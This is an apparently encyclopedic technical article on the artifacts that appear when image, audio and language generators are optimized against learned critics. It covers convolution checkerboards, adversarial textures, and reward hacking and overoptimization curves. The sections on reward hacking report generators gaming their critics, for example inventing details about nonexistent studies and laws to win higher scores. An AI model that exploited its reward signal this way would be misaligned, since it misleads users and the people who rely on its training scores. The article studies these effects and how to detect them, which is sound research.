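# Artifact signatures of optimization against learned critics in images, audio and text

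## How optimizing for an automatic judge changes what a model produces

An artifact signature is a recurring, measurable flaw or habit in a generative model's output that points to how its developers built or trained it. Some image models leave faint checkerboards or a colour cast, some speech enhancers leave whistles and clicks, and language models repeat stock phrases and layouts. One language model developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Many of these signatures appear or grow stronger when an automatic judge scores the model's outputs during training and an algorithm changes the model to raise those scores.

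Developers rely on automatic judges because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models of only one to two billion parameters, and each run still needed scores for about 307,000 responses (600 steps of 64 prompts, with eight answers per prompt).

The optimization loop is the same in every medium. A generator, which is usually a neural network but can also be a single image, sound or text adjusted directly, produces an output. A critic, meaning any automatic judge whose score or gradient is used to improve outputs, then scores it. This score is called the proxy score because it stands in for true quality, as people would judge it. An optimizer changes the generator so that its next outputs score higher, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The loop never measures true quality, so where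 the two differ, the generator is optimized for the proxy score.

### Families of critic

A full-reference metric compares an output with a known clean original. PESQ, a full-reference metric for speech, is a hand-designed formula, as are several image metrics. A perceptual loss measures the distance between two images using a neural network's internal features instead of pixels. A discriminator is the critic in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It learns to distinguish real examples from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real.

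A preference model learns to predict which of two outputs people would choose. The usual training rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that output a beats output b at 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the critic's score. Only differences between scores matter under this rule, so no particular score means "good enough". Audio developers also use networks that predict the rating a panel of listeners would give a recording. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade an answer. For images, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) adds object detectors, which check whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture.

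Critics also differ in whether they change during training. A frozen critic keeps the same weights, so its errors persist throughout. A co-trained critic, such as a GAN discriminator, keeps learning from the generator's latest outputs. If the generator finds a trick that raises its score, the discriminator then trains on the resulting outputs as examples of fakes. Preference models often fall in between, because developers freeze them for a run and may retrain them on new comparisons before the next one.

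### Four ways of applying pressure

The most direct method adjusts a single output and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Because a neural critic is differentiable, software can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel of an image, how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, computes a new gradient, and repeats. Diffusion models make an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern, and a variant of the method called DOODL adjusts that pattern instead of the finished image. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, ran DOODL for 20 steps per image, which made generation about 60 times slower.

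DRaFT trains the generator by backpropagating the critic's score through the finished image and the denoising steps into the generator's weights, so later images score higher without further search. With a critic of aesthetic quality, it learned more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning baseline. Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps worked poorly because the gradient exploded. Backpropagating through only the final step raised the average score on a human-preference critic to 0.347, compared with 0.303 for all 50 steps and 0.270 for the original model.

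Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the critic. The generator produces a batch of outputs, the critic scores them, and the algorithm makes the outputs that score above a baseline more probable and the others less probable. The weights move along the average of (R − b) ∇log π(y), where R is the score of output y, b is the baseline and π(y) is the probability that the generator gives to y. The critic affects this update only through R. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) could therefore reward images for compressing into small JPEG files. A file size is a whole number of bytes, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. Clark and colleagues needed a gradient, so they had to rewrite JPEG compression in differentiable form and reward low reconstruction error instead.

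In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n outputs, the critic scores each one, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator's weights don't change, so the method can find only outputs that the generator already produces occasionally.

Gradient ascent and backpropagation use the critic's gradient, while policy-gradient learning and best-of-n use only its scores. But Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out that backpropagation and policy-gradient learning estimate the same gradient on average if the sampling process is the same. Backpropagation follows the critic's exact gradient in each sample, including any direction that raises the score without improving the picture, while policy-gradient learning follows it only on average, with noise from random sampling.

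The same paper compared policy-gradient learning with backpropagation for training a fast image model to imitate a slow one, using similarity in the features of the image encoder CLIP as the score. Policy-gradient learning reached an FID of 18.8 and backpropagation 21.7, where FID is a distance between generated and real images and lower is better. This at most suggests that policy-gradient learning works better, since results varied by one to two points between repeat runs and the backpropagation runs also used a different sampler and a shortened gradient path. Policy-gradient training also produced artifacts, even though it avoids the critic's gradient. When it ran past its planned length, the images developed structured artifacts that the critic did not penalize.

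### Reward hacking, overoptimization and KL divergence

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a proxy score to raise it without the improvement it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues first formalized the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower expected true reward, and they prove that over all stochastic policies this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every critic is hackable in that sense, so the definition cannot be used to distinguish good critics from poor ones.

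*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to the generator before optimization. A score is a proxy if it correlates with true reward on that generator's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimizing the score leaves true reward lower than where it began. This excludes scores that never measured anything relevant. It also excludes a model that first gained real quality and then raised its score with empty habits, as long as its quality didn't fall below the starting point. A looser definition that doesn't require such a fall is more useful for studying signatures, because a habit can be obvious long before quality drops that far.

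Overoptimization is optimization carried past the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. Locating that point requires a measure of how far optimization has gone, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the generator before optimization. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs y drawn from the optimized generator, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of y under the optimized generator and the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, strictly an upper bound, which gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

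### The rise and fall of true quality

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a great many human labels, so they used a preference model with six billion parameters instead of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels to serve as proxy critics. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

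The gold score climbed, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly exploitation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

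Larger critics had a smaller β, so it was safe to optimize harder against them. Generator size mattered much less, with models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence. KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain.

Random error in the critic is not enough to explain why the curve turns down. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the range on which the critic was trained. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the critic then keeps giving higher scores for length where it no longer helps. Retraining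 the critic during optimization should therefore delay the fall. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a newly trained critic for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and also studied critics trained with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate critic.

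How far a model can usefully be optimized against a critic also depends on the critic's training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the critic. Results with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on M. Because of the logarithm, even a large increase in data raises the achievable gain only slightly.

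When Wang and colleagues trained with a penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, their gold score flattened out instead of dropping. By the end, 41 to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run, that share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Reward hacking can thus continue for hundreds of steps without a decline in quality, which is one reason to look for other signs of it.

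A weakness of all these experiments is that the gold judge is itself a model, so any feature of the output that both it and the proxy critic overrate will look like real improvement.

### Three possible causes of a signature

It is tempting to read any odd regularity in a model's output as something the critic rewarded. Two other explanations compete with that one.

The generator's architecture can produce a pattern by itself. The standard example is the checkerboard pattern from certain convolution layers, which can appear before any training.

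The critic's layers can also leave a pattern in an image, because they may pass more of the gradient back to some pixels than to their neighbours. This pattern reflects the critic's architecture and does not necessarily raise the score. Only gradient ascent and backpropagation can produce it, since the other two methods never send a gradient through the critic.

A critic's scoring can go wrong in two ways. First, it may reward a flaw. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Optimization then pushes outputs toward the flaw. Second, a flaw may leave the score unchanged. Tighkhorshid and colleagues state this precisely for critics that compare images through a frozen encoder. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's features with respect to the pixels,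 any small change δ with Jδ = 0 leaves the score the same to first order. Optimization doesn't correct such a flaw, but it doesn't favor it either, so the flaw must come from somewhere else, such as the architecture or random drift.

Experiments can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues kept the generators and the training method fixed and changed only the critic, so differences in the results must come from the critic's scoring. They compared two preference models of equal accuracy, one built on the language model Qwen and the other on Llama. Generators trained against the Qwen critic invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100% of test questions. Those trained against the Llama critic did so in only 17 to 30%, and they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered.

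Replacing backpropagation with policy-gradient learning is a less decisive test. If this removes a texture, the gradient's path may have caused the texture, but the critic may equally have a weakness that optimization can find only with an exact gradient.

Two questions therefore apply to every signature in any medium: which of these causes produced it, and whether it can serve as a warning of reward hacking while there is still time to stop training.

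## Checkerboards and grids from convolution layers

Generated images often contain a faint checkerboard pattern, visible when enlarged, that usually repeats every two or four pixels. Simple arithmetic explains how the pattern arises in the generator, and the same arithmetic applies to the gradient passed back from a critic.

### Uneven overlap in the generator

Many image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages, often with a layer called a transposed convolution, or deconvolution. The layer multiplies each input value by a small window of weights, called the kernel, and adds the result to the output. The windows for neighboring input values are offset by a few output positions, a spacing called the stride. Where windows overlap, their contributions add up.

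In one dimension, with kernel size 3 and stride 2, the first input value contributes to output positions 0, 1 and 2, the second to 2, 3 and 4, and the third to 4, 5 and 6. Away from the edges, even positions receive two contributions and odd positions receive one. In an image, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so rows of 1, 2, 1, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 4, 2, 4. If all the weights are equal, some pixels receive four times as much as their diagonal neighbours. With kernel size 4 and stride 2, every position away from the edges receives two contributions in one dimension and four in two dimensions. The counts are equal across these positions whenever the stride divides the kernel size.

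Kernels that overlap evenly can still produce uneven output, because training sets the weights. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) found in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that models with such kernels often learn weights that produce a milder version of the pattern. For a kernel with weights w0 to w3 and stride 2, a flat input of value c gives c(w0 + w2) + b at even positions and c(w1 + w3) + b at odd ones, where b is the constant bias that the layer adds everywhere. The output is flat only if w0 + w2 = w1 + w3. For kernel size 3, the condition is w0 + w2 = w1. Training can find weights that meet these conditions, but the layer doesn't enforce them.

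In *Super-Resolution Using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018) extended this condition to networks with many channels and to sub-pixel convolution, another common enlarging layer, which computes the interleaved output positions with separate filters. Each filter has its own bias, so the filters must have equal biases as well as equal sums of weights.

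The same expressions explain why strong colours show the pattern most. The bias adds the same value at every position and can produce the average colour by itself. Bright red is far from the average, so the weighted part must contribute more. The gap between even and odd positions, c(w0 + w2 − w1 − w3), grows with c.

Odena and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing transposed convolution with resize-convolution, which enlarges the grid by copying each value into a block of pixels and then applies an ordinary convolution. A GAN with transposed convolution in its last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. The two-pixel pattern remained when only the last layer used transposed convolution, and both patterns disappeared when all the layers used resize-convolution. The patterns also appeared in untrained generators with random weights, which no critic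 had influenced, so the layers alone must have produced them.

### Finding a grid in a Fourier spectrum

A Fourier spectrum shows how strongly an image varies at each horizontal and vertical frequency. A pattern that repeats every p pixels produces a sharp peak at 1/p cycles per pixel, often with further peaks at multiples of that frequency. If x and y are a pixel's column and row, the counts 1, 2, 2 and 4 equal

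2.25 + 0.75(−1)^x + 0.75(−1)^y + 0.25(−1)^(x+y).

The last three terms are peaks at half a cycle per pixel, the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. One lies on the spectrum's horizontal axis, one on its vertical axis, and one in the corner. The corner peak is a third as strong as each of the other two.

Ordinary picture content can hide such peaks. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) avoided this by giving its networks a uniformly grey picture, so any lattice in the output's spectrum had to come from the network. Two networks with ordinary transposed convolution produced a lattice, although they were trained only on the absolute difference between pixels, with no learned critic.

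Averaging the spectra of many small patches also suppresses picture content. Cardenuto, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution*. Western blots are laboratory images used to detect proteins, and fraudulent papers sometimes include fabricated ones. Two of the four generators tested, CycleGAN and Pix2Pix, use kernel size 3 with stride 2. Classifiers using the averaged peaks distinguished the four generators and real blots with 99.6% balanced accuracy. Accuracy dropped to about 86% when classifiers trained only on real blots had to flag images from unfamiliar generators. A grid can therefore identify a generator very reliably if that generator is among the known candidates.

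*Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (2026) reduces the spectrum of a model's internal features to a single grid score, 10 log₁₀(E_axis/E_diag), where E_axis is the middle- and high-frequency energy near the two axes and E_diag is the energy in matching diagonal sectors. The score rose steadily with the strength of a grid added to synthetic backgrounds, while white noise changed it by less than 0.12 decibels. A grid whose peaks lay on the diagonals would lower the score.

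### Checkerboards in the critic's gradient

An image critic usually shrinks its input in stages, often by strided convolution. The layer moves a kernel across the image in steps of more than one pixel and outputs one weighted sum per step. With kernel size 3 and stride 2, output j is z_j = k0·v_2j + k1·v_(2j+1) + k2·v_(2j+2), where v are the pixels and k the weights. Backpropagation then gives pixel i the gradient

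∂L/∂v_i = Σ_j g_j k_(i−2j),

where L is the loss, g_j is the gradient at output j, and the sum covers every output whose window contains pixel i. This is a transposed convolution with the same kernel and stride. Even pixels receive two terms and odd pixels one, so the gradient arrives as a checkerboard.

*Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) gives the general formula and confirms the effect in a small image classifier. Sending a constant gradient backwards through the classifier's second layer produced a checkerboard, and a fixed averaging layer before each strided convolution removed it. With these layers, test accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and from 85.2% to 86.3% for the larger ResNet-101. Cleaner gradients may explain only part of the gain, since the averaging layers also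 smooth the features on the forward pass.

Odena and colleagues tested whether such gradients cause artifacts in generated images. They used a GAN whose generator had no bias for or against checkerboards, and changed the first layer of the discriminator. A stride of 2 in that layer led to strong two-pixel patterns, while an ordinary convolution with stride 1 led to very mild ones.

The discriminator was clearly responsible, but the result has two possible explanations. The stride makes the gradient uneven, and it also limits what the discriminator can detect. A pattern that repeats every two pixels looks the same at every position a stride-2 kernel visits, so it adds a constant to each of the layer's outputs, much as a change in brightness would. The discriminator may therefore penalize the pattern less.

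### Perceptual loss compared with plain error

If a critic contributes to grid artifacts, replacing it should change them. Two groups each compared a simpler measure with a perceptual loss built from the features after the fourth convolution layer of VGG-16, an image classifier.

Sugawara and colleagues trained small super-resolution networks to enlarge pictures fourfold, using either the VGG loss or mean squared error between pixels. Networks with transposed or sub-pixel convolution produced checkerboards under both losses, and the patterns were stronger under the VGG loss. A network with resize-convolution produced none under either. The pattern therefore came from the enlarging layer, and the loss affected how much of it remained. A likely reason for the difference is that squared error penalizes every deviating pixel, while a perceptual loss penalizes a deviation only to the extent that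 it changes the features. The comparison is imperfect because the squared-error networks learned only the brightness of the images, while the VGG networks learned all three colour channels.

*Low Photon Budget Phase Retrieval with Perceptual Loss Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Goy and colleagues, 2019) reports a grid artifact that depended on the critic. The task was to reconstruct how an object shifts the phase of light passing through it, using a camera that records only intensity. The researchers trained a network on 9,500 examples with the VGG loss and compared it with one trained to maximize the Pearson correlation between its output and the true image, a pixel measure that differs from squared error. In low light, the VGG-trained network's output had a sharp spectral peak at a period of four pixels, which was absent from both the true images and the correlation-trained network's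 output. The peak lay on the diagonals of the spectrum, where an axis-aligned grid score would miss it.

The overlap formula doesn't predict that peak, because VGG-16 has no strided convolution up to the layer used here. It shrinks the image by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Deng and colleagues therefore tested the critic directly by adding a faint wave of one frequency at a time to clean images. The VGG loss responded irregularly around the four-pixel period. They found that adjusting the contaminated images to minimize the loss removed the four-pixel wave more thoroughly than waves of neighbouring frequencies.

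They had expected the opposite, that the VGG loss would penalize the artifact very little. They now suspect that training matches the true image closely at the four-pixel period and less closely at nearby frequencies, so the well-matched frequency stands out. They did not examine VGG's weights to confirm this. If they are right, the grid appears because the critic weights some frequencies more heavily than others, not because it rewards the grid itself.

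In *QualiTeacher*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a critic that may reward grids. They trained networks to remove snow, haze and other defects from photographs, using automatic quality scores because no clean originals existed. Optimizing directly for higher scores sometimes introduced grid-like patterns in the background. Shorter training reduced the patterns but didn't eliminate them. The researchers suspected MUSIQ, one of their three critics, because the best photographs in its training set tend to contain sharp, repetitive textures. When they replaced MUSIQ with another critic, TOPIQ, the grids disappeared.

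This is good evidence that MUSIQ was the cause, but not that it gives grids higher scores, because the replacement changed the path of the gradient as well as the scoring. Scoring the same pictures with and without an added grid would help to separate the two effects.

### Grids in image autoencoders

Many current image generators work on compressed images. An autoencoder's encoder compresses the training images, and its decoder turns the generator's output back into pixels. Developers usually train the autoencoder with a mixture of pixel error, perceptual loss and, in many cases, an adversarial loss based on a discriminator's score. The decoder can therefore add a grid to a model's pictures before anyone trains the model on human preferences.

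Alibaba's Qwen team saw grids in repetitive textures, such as bushes, while fine-tuning a decoder. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), balancing the pixel error against the perceptual loss reduced them. The team dropped the adversarial loss because the discriminator stopped giving useful guidance once the reconstructions were good. The successor model, described in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), also has no adversarial loss and combines pixel error, LPIPS (a widely used perceptual loss) and a term that aligns the compressed representation with another network's features.

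In *VIVAT*, Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) attribute the grids in their autoencoder to giving the adversarial loss too much weight, and they recommend lowering it. Raising the same weight is one of their remedies for blur, so the two corrections conflict. In other 2025 experiments, however, an adversarial loss reduced checkerboards.

These observations come from tuning and don't show whether the critics' gradients or their scoring caused the grids, but they do suggest that relying too heavily on one critic is risky. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports that combining pixel and perceptual losses kept a GAN-trained compression model from exploiting the weaknesses of a single loss. The paper also describes a much coarser grid, in which neighbouring tiles had mismatched colours because perceptual and adversarial losses tend to be insensitive to gradual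 changes across an image.

### Fixes and what they leave behind

Resize-convolution removes the visible checkerboard in the generator itself. But it still builds each output pixel from a regular combination of neighbouring pixels, and Cardenuto and colleagues note that the resulting periodic traces can remain detectable in a spectrum. It was also slower in super-resolution tests by Sugawara and colleagues, taking 5.5 to 7 times as long as sub-pixel convolution.

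Their own solution was a fixed smoothing filter after the enlarging layer. If the layer enlarges by a factor of U, the filter averages over a sliding window of U by U pixels. Every such window contains each value of a pattern with period U equally often, so the average is constant and the pattern disappears. The filter can repair a trained network, but training with it in place gave better pictures. The filter added 16 to 58% to the running time of sub-pixel convolution.

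Averaging also weakens real detail at nearby frequencies. In Kinoshita and Kiya's image-enhancement tests, smoothing layers removed the lattice from both networks' output. On underexposed photographs, pixel accuracy fell from 16.9 to 16.3 decibels in one network and rose from 20.2 to 20.5 in the other.

When gradient ascent changes a single image, the usual remedy is jitter, which shifts the image by a different offset before each step. The checkerboard in the gradient then falls on different pixels each time and partly cancels out. Odena and colleagues found that jitter weakened the artifacts but did not remove them all in DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a classifier detects in a picture. Some of the noise in such images does not form a regular grid that jitter could cancel.

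Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *High Visual-Fidelity Learned Video Compression*, instead penalize periodicity during training. Their model's mixture of pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses made checkerboards more likely, particularly at low bitrates. The penalty works in three steps:

1. Divide the original and the reconstructed frame into blocks as wide as the checkerboard's period.
2. Average all the blocks of each frame into a single block.
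3. Add the squared difference between the two average blocks to the loss.

Averaging the blocks of an image removes most of the picture content, which varies from block to block, and leaves the repeating grid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in this penalty, and the bright spots disappeared from the spectrum of the model that had it. But the designer must know the grid's period in advance, and a grid in one small part of the frame hardly changes the average.

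Xiao and colleagues used a penalty that doesn't depend on a known period. They scored a crop of a restored image, then cropped the damaged image, restored that crop and scored it. The penalty is the difference between the two scores, which assumes that a trick for raising the score won't work equally well both ways. Using the penalty removed the grid from their example pictures, but a very small number of other images still had one.

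### What a grid proves

A grid can also appear, and grow stronger, while a model's weights stay fixed. *Mi-Ripple* (Chen, Xu and Wang, 2026) studied commercial image editors that repeatedly edited their own output. The study searched 69 images from two services for isolated spectral peaks. All 43 images from one service had a lattice. From the other service, none of the 20 images at 1280 by 720 pixels had one, but all six at 1536 by 1024 did. The larger images were all portraits of one character, so resolution may not be the only cause.

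Chen and colleagues also analysed sequences of ten edits by seven families of models, all starting from the same photograph. They measured how closely each result matched a shifted copy of itself to detect repeating patterns. In the three sequences from Grok Imagine, the strength of a five-pixel pattern rose from 0.17–0.19 to 0.65–0.87. Images from Qwen's editor had a six-pixel pattern at every step, but its strength rose only from 0.43 to 0.46.

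The formula R_n = I + αR_(n−1) describes how a grid might accumulate over repeated edits. Here R_n is the grid's strength after n edits, I is what each edit adds, and α is the share that survives from the previous image. If α is below 1, the strength levels off at I/(1 − α), so a grid that keeps 80% of its strength at each step ends up five times as strong as a single edit would make it. Chen and colleagues offer the formula only as a description and didn't fit it to their data. The grid's growth from one edit to the next required no optimization, though a critic could have contributed to the original pattern, since the editors' developers may well have used perceptual losses or discriminators in training.

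The same researchers point out that the spectrum alone can't show whether a lattice comes from the generator, resizing or a watermark. Real photographs can have peaks too. On the researchers' measure of spectral anomaly, three photographs had a median of 1.73, compared with 4.13 to 4.61 for three sources of generated images, but one photograph reached 3.12 because of repeated structures in the scene and JPEG compression blocks. Filtering can also remove the evidence. When the researchers weakened only the isolated peaks in one generated image, the anomaly in a patch of its background fell from 3.49 to 1.77, about the photographs' median.

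A grid is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking unless a comparison rules out the other causes. An untrained copy of the generator or a flat grey input can reveal a pattern that comes from the architecture. For a model with an autoencoder, the equivalent test is to pass real photographs through only the encoder and decoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) applied this test to a loss of fine detail, not a grid. The autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of the change in the spectrum, and the diffusion model added 1.6%.

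During reward training, the natural baseline is the reference model's output at the same resolution, in the same file format and after the same number of edits. A spectral peak that is absent from this baseline and grows as training continues suggests that optimization caused it. Repeating the run with a different critic can then show whether the grid depends on the original critic.

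## Fine textures that exploit a frozen critic

An adversarial texture is a fine pattern that strongly changes a network's score but means little or nothing to a viewer. It usually lacks the fixed period of a checkerboard, and its details depend on both the critic's layers and its learned weights. The simplest way to make one is to run gradient ascent on a single image, without a generator.

### What unconstrained ascent produces

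Researchers first used this kind of ascent to find out what image classifiers detect. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. The researcher picks one part of a network, often a channel, which is a group of units that detect the same feature at every position in the image. Gradient ascent then starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase that part's response.

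Olah and colleagues tried to picture the features detected by units in GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, by optimizing images to activate those units. The resulting images were full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, to which the network responded strongly. Carefully tuning the step size didn't help. Longer runs brought out some of what the units really detect, but the noise still dominated. Optimizing an image for a whole class gives a similar result. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe the usual outcome for an ordinary network as a grainy version of the starting image.

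Extreme pixel values and repeated motifs are also common. If the score keeps rising as a pixel gets brighter, ascent brightens the pixel to the top of its range. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a motif that raises a channel's response in one place will usually raise it wherever a copy appears. Similar patterns appear in generators tuned on rewards, where *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns among the common results.

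### Why many invisible changes add up

A faint pattern can have a large effect even on a linear critic. Such a critic's score is w·x, the sum of w_i x_i over n pixel values. Raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε adds ε|w_i| per value, for a total gain of ε Σ|w_i|. If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by only ε√(Σw_i²).

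When all the weights have the same magnitude, the ratio of these two quantities is √n. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 786,432 and the ratio is about 887. If the weights are normally distributed, the ratio for the same image is about 708.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight is +0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The matched pattern raises the score by about 3.1, while random noise of the same strength changes it by about 0.0035. A critic can therefore barely respond to random noise but respond strongly to an equally faint pattern whose signs match its weights. The ratio of the two effects grows with resolution and doubles when the image's width and height both double.

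This explains the size of the effect but not why the pattern is fine. If all the weights were positive, the best change would be a uniform brightening. A fine texture appears because the signs of a real critic's gradient vary from pixel to pixel. Olah and colleagues don't consider the cause fully understood, but they think strided convolution and pooling, which leave checkerboards in the gradient, are an important part of it. The training data probably contribute too. In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency. Photographs therefore contain little variation at the highest frequencies, so training on them does little to control how the critic responds there.

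Real networks are only approximately linear, and only for small changes. For a change δ, the score is roughly

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. As δ grows, units inside the network switch on or off and the original gradient becomes a poor guide, which is why ascent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Some outputs also saturate. A class probability cannot exceed 1, and Olah and colleagues note that the easiest way to raise one is often to make the other classes less likely. They got better pictures by maximizing the class score before its conversion to a probability. The figure of 887 therefore describes the advantage near the starting image and does not predict how far ascent can raise the score.

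Networks of every size remain linear enough for the exploit to work. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) note in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that classifiers from the smallest up to CLIP are vulnerable to such perturbations, and that a perturbation made for one network often fools others. A held-out critic may therefore share some of the training critic's weaknesses.

### Changing how the search moves

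The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies, either by adding a loss term for differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. Blurring in effect penalizes each Fourier component according to its frequency. Both methods reduce the noise but also weaken real edges, so a filter that preserves edges while smoothing works slightly better. These penalties only suppress the noise, so they reveal little about why the critic responds to it.

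Random transformations are more informative, and they extend the jitter used against checkerboards. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small transformations were very effective against the noise, which suggests that the exploit depends on precise alignment with the critic. If the critic is linear and a wave of period p is perfectly aligned with it, shifting the wave by d pixels multiplies its contribution to the score by cos(2πd/p). A one-pixel shift reverses the contribution of a wave with a period of two pixels, but preserves 99.8% of it when the period is 100 pixels. Averaging over random shifts therefore cancels fine textures and preserves larger shapes.

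A third remedy changes the coordinates used for ascent. Olah and colleagues represented the image by its Fourier components, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images, and removed the usual correlations between colours. If the image's component at frequency f is a(f)u(f) and ascent adjusts u, the chain rule multiplies the resulting change in the image by a(f)². With a(f) = 1/f, a component at 100 cycles per image changes 10,000 times less than one at a single cycle for the same pixel gradient. Every image is still reachable, and the score's maxima are the same, but adding fine noise is no longer the fastest way to raise the score. By contrast, steps that change every pixel by the same magnitude, as in the linear argument, increase high frequencies.

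Part of the noise therefore comes from optimizing pixels directly, which makes a fine pattern as easy to add as broad shading. It is unclear whether the new coordinates prevent the noise or only delay it, because the runs had not converged. The images kept improving as Olah and colleagues increased the number of steps exponentially. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy.

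Fort and Lakshminarayanan obtained a similar effect by writing the change to an image as a sum of pictures at different resolutions. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used this to create whole images with CLIP as the only critic and no generator. Their image is

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r resize(P_r)),

where P_r is a picture of r by r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and the tanh function keeps brightness within range. They adjusted all the pictures at once for 100 steps, so that the image's CLIP features moved closer to those of a text description. At each step they also added random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels.

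The method produced recognizable scenes, including volcanic eruptions and Cambridge on a winter night, with a spectrum close to the 1/f² spectrum of photographs. Direct ascent on pixels produced noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and an ensemble of three CLIP models without the multiple resolutions produced some structure but no coherent picture.

The method doesn't rule out adversarial textures, because the largest picture in the sum could still contain any of them. It still avoids them, probably because a broad change can build up at every resolution, while a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel averages out in the coarser pictures. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they lack a complete theory.

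This experiment shows that whether ascent ends in noise depends on the search method as well as the critic. CLIP reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features, so a recognizable image and one that looks like noise can have nearly the same features. Reward hacking can still occur without noise, because CLIP can also give a high score to an image that spells out the description in letters. Fort and Whitaker discouraged this by penalizing similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

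### Critics with gradients that resemble objects

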